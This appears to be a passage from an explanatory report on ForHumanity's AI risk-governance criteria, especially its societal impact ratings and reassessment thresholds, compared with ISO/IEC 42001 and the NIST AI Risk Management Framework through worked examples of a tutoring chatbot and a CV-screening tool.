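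Carrier's analysis looks separately at four "spheres of influence": individuals, communities, nation-states and humanity. A sentencing algorithm shows why an average across them would mislead, because it can change a defendant's life while most of society is unaware of it. In each sphere, the company rates the system on four metrics:

| Level | Importance (part of life affected) | Saturation (market share) | Authority (trust in its information) | Dependency (cost of leaving) |
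|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbies and fun | Unrecognised | Not trusted | None |
| 2 | Facts | Building influence | Doubted but consulted | Slight discomfort |
| 3 | Shopping and daily life | Influential | One of many good sources | Social cost |
| 4 | Social and political views | Saturated | Key source | Economic or reputational harm |
| 5 | Health, money and work | Dominating | Primary source | Harm to rights or survival |
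| 6 | Core beliefs and family | Monopolist | – | Leaving is impossible |

Users may not notice how a system influences them, or may be embarrassed to admit it. Carrier therefore suggests anonymous surveys and expects specialists to look for subconscious manipulation through features such as likes, follower counts and content that provokes an emotional response. Their findings can raise the importance rating by one or two levels.

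When a system crosses a threshold in any sphere, the Algorithmic Risk Committee should start a new risk assessment. Carrier calls this a "complete reset", in which the company looks for new risks, chooses new treatments and applies them.

### A tutoring chatbot that spreads

Suppose a company sells a tutoring chatbot in a country with four million pupils. At first, 400 of the 1,000 pupils at one school use it for optional homework help. A few years later, 2.8 million pupils use it, and the education ministry counts the marks it gives towards places at selective schools. The company has set its saturation thresholds at 1, 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent. For individuals, it measures the share of homework time a pupil spends with the chatbot.

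| Sphere | Importance | Saturation | Authority | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual (a pupil) | 2 → 5 | 3 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 2 → 5 |
| Community (the first school) | 2 → 4 | 4 → 6 | 2 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
| Nation-state | 2 → 4 | 1 → 5 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
| Humanity | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

Twelve of the 16 ratings rise. Importance reaches 5 for pupils because the marks now affect their future work, and 4 for the school and the country because the tutor has started to teach history and politics. A pupil who refuses to use the tutor loses marks she needs for a school place, so her dependency is 5. The school and the ministry have cut teaching posts and would have to pay to restore them.

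The Algorithmic Risk Committee reassesses the tutor whenever its national saturation crosses a threshold, at 40,000, 400,000, 1.2 million and 2.4 million pupils. The ministry's decision about school places also triggers a reassessment. The decision raises the tutor's importance and dependency on it without adding any pupils, so counting users would not be enough.

Suppose the committee finds that the tutor unfairly marks down 2 per cent of pupils, mostly those who write in a second language. At the first school that was eight pupils, whose marks a teacher could correct. Now it is 56,000, some of whom will lose a school place, and the harm has risen from annoyance to discrimination. The committee could require teachers to confirm the marks, offer a written alternative to pupils who opt out, and withhold marks from the ministry until developers fix the fault.

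A specialist could have flagged the problem much earlier by using the adjustment for manipulation. If the tutor used daily streaks to keep pupils online late at night, the specialist could have raised its importance from 2 to 3 or 4 while it was still in one school.

### Who sets the thresholds

The company chose these percentages itself, because Carrier sets no numerical cut-offs. He says only that at least one threshold must lie between 5,000 and 2 billion users. If the tutoring company had set its first national threshold at 25 per cent, saturation would not have triggered a national reassessment until a million pupils were using the tutor. The company could also shrink its 70 per cent share by defining its market as all study aids, including textbooks.

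An auditor can check that the company set its thresholds in advance and acted on them, but has no published standard for judging whether they are too high. The detailed certification criteria may include one. If not, ForHumanity could publish default thresholds for each sector and require companies to justify any departures.

A company also knows only its own share. Chung and Crafer list the analysis among the tools for detecting the combined effects of several systems, but rivals seldom exchange figures. If three tutors each had 30 per cent of pupils and ran on the same underlying model, one error could reach 90 per cent of the country's pupils. Each company would record only its own 30 per cent, so probably only a regulator or the ministry would see the whole problem.

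Carrier asks companies to avoid excessive saturation "at all costs", either by lowering barriers to rivals or by not expanding. He concedes that businesses treat market share as a measure of success and that the resulting risks have required regulation, sometimes including antitrust action. Few boards would turn customers away on the advice of a risk committee, and a tutoring company that turned schools away might lose them to a rival with no such committee. Lowering barriers is more realistic. If schools could easily move pupils' records to another tutor, they could leave more easily and the company would have a weaker hold on the market.

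He also wants a company's tolerance for risk to fall as its influence grows, although he expects wealth and overconfidence to raise it. Management sets the tolerance, so this will remain a hope unless ForHumanity makes it a criterion.

### The assessor pool after release

ForHumanity's documents differ on the role of the pool of assessors once a system is in use. In February 2022, Carrier wrote that monitoring and incident reports would then take over, and that the company would reconvene the assessors only for a "refresh" of the whole system. In the same month, Carrier and Narayanan called for assessors' input throughout the system's life, including its retirement. By April, Carrier was relying on the pool to judge a system's authority as it grew.

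Later guidance mostly supports a continuing role for assessors. Chung and Crafer involve them from design to decommissioning, as does ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement*. Leong and Chung require a review of necessity at least once a year while a system operates, and that review must include the assessors' views. The undated guide suggests quick methods, such as polls, for gathering views after release.

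No later version of either 2022 paper is publicly known, and Chung and Crafer still linked to both in 2025. In August 2026, ForHumanity's *FH Risk Management Framework* still listed the paper on societal impact as an introduction and the template for such risks as "to be created". A company could therefore cite the February paper as a reason never to call its assessors back.

For the tutoring chatbot, that would mean consulting only people around one school, even as it spread to 2.8 million pupils, provided the company never rebuilt the software. Consulting the same people again would not be enough either, since they cannot speak for pupils in remote villages or for the ministry's admissions staff. The Ethics Committee should reassess whether the pool is complete each time the chatbot crosses a threshold.

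## How the requirements compare with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF

ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) address many of the same topics as ForHumanity's criteria, but neither requires a company to set up a committee. Both let the company decide who does the work.

ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI work. An organisation can hire an outside body to certify that it meets the requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the full text as an Indian standard. The European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) records that CEN approved the same text in March 2026 "without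 any modification".

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* in January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size in any sector, and there is no official certificate for following it. Its advice falls under four functions. "Govern" deals with policies and responsibilities, "map" with a system's context and possible effects, "measure" with assessment, and "manage" with the treatment of risks.

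### The pending revision of the NIST framework

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. No revised text is publicly known as of late 2026. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among its future work. In June 2026, the framework's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, still described version 1.0 as "being revised".

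On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* The next day, NIST updated its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), which still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. This change in terminology is separate from the revision of the framework, though the two are easy to confuse.

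The revision could affect the comparison with ForHumanity because GOVERN 3, the part of the framework closest to ForHumanity's requirement for varied perspectives, concerns diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce. NIST could hardly follow the order without rewriting GOVERN 3. GOVERN 5, which covers feedback from people outside the development team, could stay unchanged because it doesn't depend on those terms.

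### Five points of comparison

| | ForHumanity | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI RMF 1.0 (paraphrased) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees or roles | Two standing committees, or designated officers in small firms | Assigned roles (5.3, A.3.2) | Documented roles and responsible executives (GOVERN 2) |
| Ethical decisions | Trained ethics officers decide some and advise on others | Management; no separate ethics role | Executives, with input from a diverse team (GOVERN 2 and 3) |
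| Outside and diverse input | Required assessor pool | Guidance to consider diverse expertise and consult experts where necessary | Feedback from outside the team, and from affected communities as necessary (GOVERN 5, MEASURE 1.3) |
| Societal impact | Ratings in four spheres, with thresholds for reassessment | Impact assessment at planned intervals or when the company proposes significant changes (6.1.4, 8.4, A.5.2 to A.5.5) | Assessment of likely effects on society (MAP 5) |
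| Outside verification | Pass-or-fail audit | Optional certification | None required |

Anyone who needs the exact wording of a NIST provision should consult the framework itself, especially while NIST is revising it.

### Who decides

Clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to make somebody responsible for meeting the standard and for reporting on how well the management system performs. Under Control A.3.2, the company must also allocate AI roles "according to the needs of the organization". The accompanying guidance lists areas that may need a defined role, such as safety, privacy, human oversight and impact assessment, but it does not list ethics.

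Suppose the maker of the CV-screening tool must decide whether women's selection rate may be as low as 73 per cent of men's. Under clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, designated managers must approve the risk treatment and accept any remaining risk. The clause does not prevent the company from designating managers whose bonuses depend on the tool's release. ForHumanity would have ethics officers set the fairness threshold, but it lets management set the risk tolerance. The two schemes therefore differ more in whose objections the company must record before release than in who can release the tool.

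NIST asks for clear roles, training and executives who take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (GOVERN 2), and for a diverse team to inform those decisions (GOVERN 3). A company could follow both without employing anyone trained in ethics.

Companies can also leave out some of the controls in ISO/IEC 42001. They must compare their own controls with the 38 in Annex A and write a "statement of applicability" that justifies each inclusion and exclusion. They can exclude a control if, for example, a risk assessment finds it unnecessary, so a company could exclude A.3.2 on roles or A.5.5 on societal impacts. It would still have to assign the main responsibilities (clause 5.3) and assess the system's consequences for society (clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4), because only controls can be excluded.

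ForHumanity's "should" criteria offer a similar way out, but even a small firm cannot opt out of having somebody perform the two committees' functions.

### Outside views and societal impact

Most of ISO/IEC 42001's material on outside views is guidance. It advises companies to consider the need for diverse expertise and, "where necessary", to consult researchers, specialists and users about a system's effects on people. Companies can ignore this advice without justifying that choice in their statement of applicability. They must identify the relevant "interested parties" and those parties' requirements, but an auditor would probably have no grounds to fail the maker of the CV tool just for never speaking to a rejected applicant.

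NIST's advice is more demanding, though no certification depends on following it. Under GOVERN 5, organisations should collect and use feedback from outside the team that built or deployed the system. Under MEASURE 1.3, they should use independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers, and consult users and affected communities where the organisation's risk tolerance makes it necessary.

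ISO/IEC 42001 offers more on reporting concerns than ForHumanity's published guidance on its committees. Control A.3.3 requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system. The related guidance recommends anonymous or confidential reporting, powers for investigators, and protection from reprisals for investigators and those who report. Protection from reprisals would also benefit an ethics officer who lost an argument over the CV tool.

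All three schemes address harm to society. Under clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001, a company must assess how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. The standard's examples of societal impact include employment, elections, criminal justice and greenhouse gas emissions. ForHumanity's four metrics would not capture emissions, because they measure a system's hold on people.

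ForHumanity's method is better at detecting growth. Clause 8.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an assessment at planned intervals or when the company proposes significant changes. The tutoring chatbot could have spread nationwide without software changes. Its maker could argue that more customers are not a significant change and wait for the next planned assessment, whose date it chooses. ForHumanity's saturation thresholds would require new assessments as the chatbot spread. The company could get most of this benefit under ISO/IEC 42001 by defining a tenfold rise in users as a significant change.

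A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives more detailed guidance on impact assessment. IEC (2025) describes the standard, published on 28 May 2025, as suitable for organisations of any size. ISO (2025) recommends assessments from design to monitoring after release. The standard itself, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2025), has separate sections on people the system directly affects and on other relevant parties, and includes a sample template. It would help the maker of the CV tool consider rejected applicants, who are neither its customers nor its users. However, ISO/IEC 42001, which is older, does not require companies to use ISO/IEC 42005.

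### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42006, also from 2025, sets rules for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. India's accreditation board, NABCB, quotes many of these rules in its checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*. As in ForHumanity's scheme, a certification body may not sell its audit clients advice on managing AI. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name.

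Auditors need at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI, and at least 24 hours of relevant audit training. If a client withholds confidential material that the auditors need, the certification audit cannot take place until the client grants access. This safeguard is useful for AI systems because companies often treat source code and training data as trade secrets.

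The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise the labelling of products. The maker of the CV tool could advertise that its management system is certified, but not that the tool is. A buyer cannot learn from the certificate alone which controls the company left out. The standard requires a company to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so the buyer may have to make disclosure a condition of the contract.

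ForHumanity's criteria allow fewer differences of this kind, so its certificates should be easier to compare. However, no organisation is publicly known to hold one, while companies can already seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification from accredited bodies, including BSI and DNV.

### ForHumanity's comments to NIST

ForHumanity tried to persuade NIST to adopt its approach before the framework existed. In *Comments of ForHumanity In the Matter of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Carrier, Potkewitz and colleagues (2021) called for oversight committees, culpable boards, trained professionals to make ethical choices, and pass-or-fail audits by third parties. NIST instead produced voluntary guidance organized around functions.

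A year later, ForHumanity's *In regards to NIST AI RMF Draft #2 Feedback* (2022) criticised the framework's second draft. Four of its criticisms concern matters that ForHumanity assigns to its required committees or to top management. The final framework addresses these four to different degrees.

ForHumanity repeated Carrier's objection to leaving ethical decisions to developers, and recommended that "objective, expert evaluators" manage ethical risk. The objection still largely applies to the final NIST framework, which endorses social responsibility and asks organisations to involve people beyond the development team, but does not reserve moral decisions for ethics specialists.

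ForHumanity also wrote that the draft considered direct effects but neglected long-term, systemic ones, such as AI's influence on voting. That criticism would be too harsh for the final version, because its summary acknowledges long-term and systemic risks and MAP 5 extends the assessment of impacts to communities and society. However, it has no method like ForHumanity's for deciding when a system has grown enough to need a new assessment.

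The third complaint was a "general deficiency of accountability and oversight" among senior executives and boards. GOVERN 2 addresses this better for executives than for directors, because it makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. Neither group faces a penalty for ignoring voluntary guidance, so the "board culpability" that Carrier and his colleagues wanted would have to come from law or a contract.

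ForHumanity warned that diverse input could itself become an "attack vector". For example, a rival's employees could join a consultation on the CV tool and submit false reports to delay its release. Declarations of interest would catch some of these employees. The company should also investigate alarming reports before acting on them.

### Disclosure of residual risk

ForHumanity called disclosure of residual risk the most critical change NIST could make. It wrote that NIST's draft had no process for unmitigated risk, and it wanted providers to disclose the remaining risk to a system's buyers and end users. It compared this disclosure to the list of side effects that comes with an approved drug.

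The final framework nearly meets this request. MANAGE 1.4 calls for organisations to document the negative residual risks to buyers and end users. It appears to use the same definition of residual risk that ForHumanity had given four months earlier, "the sum of all unmitigated risks". But NIST had also held workshops and taken comments from many others, and no known source shows that the wording came from ForHumanity.

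The shared definition is poor because it leaves out the risk that remains after partial mitigation. If developers halve the chance that the CV tool misreads plain-text files, they have mitigated the risk, but the tool can still misread files and harm applicants. ForHumanity's usual definition, the risk that remains after treatment, covers this case. The word "sum" also implies that a company can add a privacy breach and a lost interview in one unit, which it usually cannot. A list of the remaining harms would be more useful to a buyer than a total.

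ForHumanity has the strictest rule of the three because it requires companies to disclose the residual risk. MANAGE 1.4 calls for documentation, which a company can keep in its files. Elsewhere in the NIST framework, this documentation is meant to inform end users, but nobody is required to send it to them. ISO/IEC 42001 requires management to accept the residual risk, and control A.8.2 requires the company to give users "necessary information", without specifying that this includes the residual risk.

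Even that rule would miss rejected applicants, who neither buy nor use the CV tool. The comparison with medicine fails here because the person who reads about a drug's side effects is usually the one who would suffer them and can refuse the drug. ForHumanity could require employers to pass the disclosure on to applicants and give them a way to request human review.

### Fixed bodies or flexible roles

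A fixed body is easier to check because an auditor can ask to see the Ethics Committee's members, training records, minutes and published code, and can fail a company that has none. If a standard only requires roles that suit the company's needs, the auditor first has to judge what those needs are. Fixed bodies also help buyers, since an employer comparing five CV-screening tools would know whom to ask about each fairness threshold. Without a common structure, that person might be a lawyer at one supplier and a product manager at another.

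Carrier and colleagues write that companies usually divide AI risk among separate teams for quality, safety, security and data protection, and rarely combine outside ethics advice with the teams' findings, so the board cannot form a coherent view. Their evidence is modest (two industry surveys and their contributors' experience), but the problem is plausible, and a committee that receives every team's report is a sensible remedy.

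Flexible roles make better use of an organisation's existing staff and committees. A hospital may have a clinical ethics committee whose members know its patients and are respected by its doctors. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the hospital can give that committee responsibility for AI. Under ForHumanity's rules, the members would need training in Algorithm Ethics and would have to take on the Code of Ethics and its related reports. Some hospitals would find it easier to create a second committee, and doctors might then be unsure which one to consult. In a firm of twelve people, a committee would probably consist of the existing developers and their manager.

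Flexibility also reduces the temptation to set up a committee only to satisfy the auditor. But it makes it easier for a company to have no effective oversight, because the company can give the role to a junior employee without the time or authority to object.

The OECD takes a middle position in its due diligence guidance for AI. It assigns oversight to senior management and wider responsibility to the board, and asks companies to "consider" a dedicated committee with independent outside experts. Including outside experts is a good idea that ForHumanity could adopt for its Ethics Committee. But because the OECD's recommendation is optional, it gives an auditor little to test.

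A standard would do better to list the decisions that must be made independently, such as setting the fairness threshold and accepting serious residual risk, than to prescribe which bodies make them. Each organization would name who makes each decision, show that this person is competent and has no stake in the product's release, and publish the arrangement. The hospital could name its existing committee, and the small firm could hire an outside specialist for a few days a year. Auditors could check both arrangements. ForHumanity already takes this approach in part by allowing designated officers.

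### From an ISO certificate to ForHumanity's criteria

A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would not have to start again to meet ForHumanity's criteria. It could reuse its risk assessments, training records, internal audits and incident procedures. ForHumanity's published guidance suggests that it would still need to add:

- an Ethics Committee of trained ethics officers and an Algorithmic Risk Committee, or officers with Duty Designation Letters;
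- a public Code of Ethics, public principles for its use of data, and a public Ethical Risk Assessment;
- records of who made each Ethical Choice and why, including the necessity and proportionality assessments;
- a trained assessor pool that the Ethics Committee has judged sufficiently diverse;
- thresholds for the Systemic Societal Impact Analysis, with a new risk assessment whenever the system crosses one;
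- disclosure of residual risk to users, and the Data Transparency Document on bias and poor data;
- a separate audit against ForHumanity's criteria.

The detailed criteria for each scheme may add to this list. Companies would probably resist the publication requirement most. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company decide which interested parties see the results of its impact assessment, so the maker of the CV tool could have passed its ISO audit without telling applicants that the tool penalised employment gaps. To meet ForHumanity's criteria, the company's lawyers would have to approve a public report that a rejected applicant could use in court.
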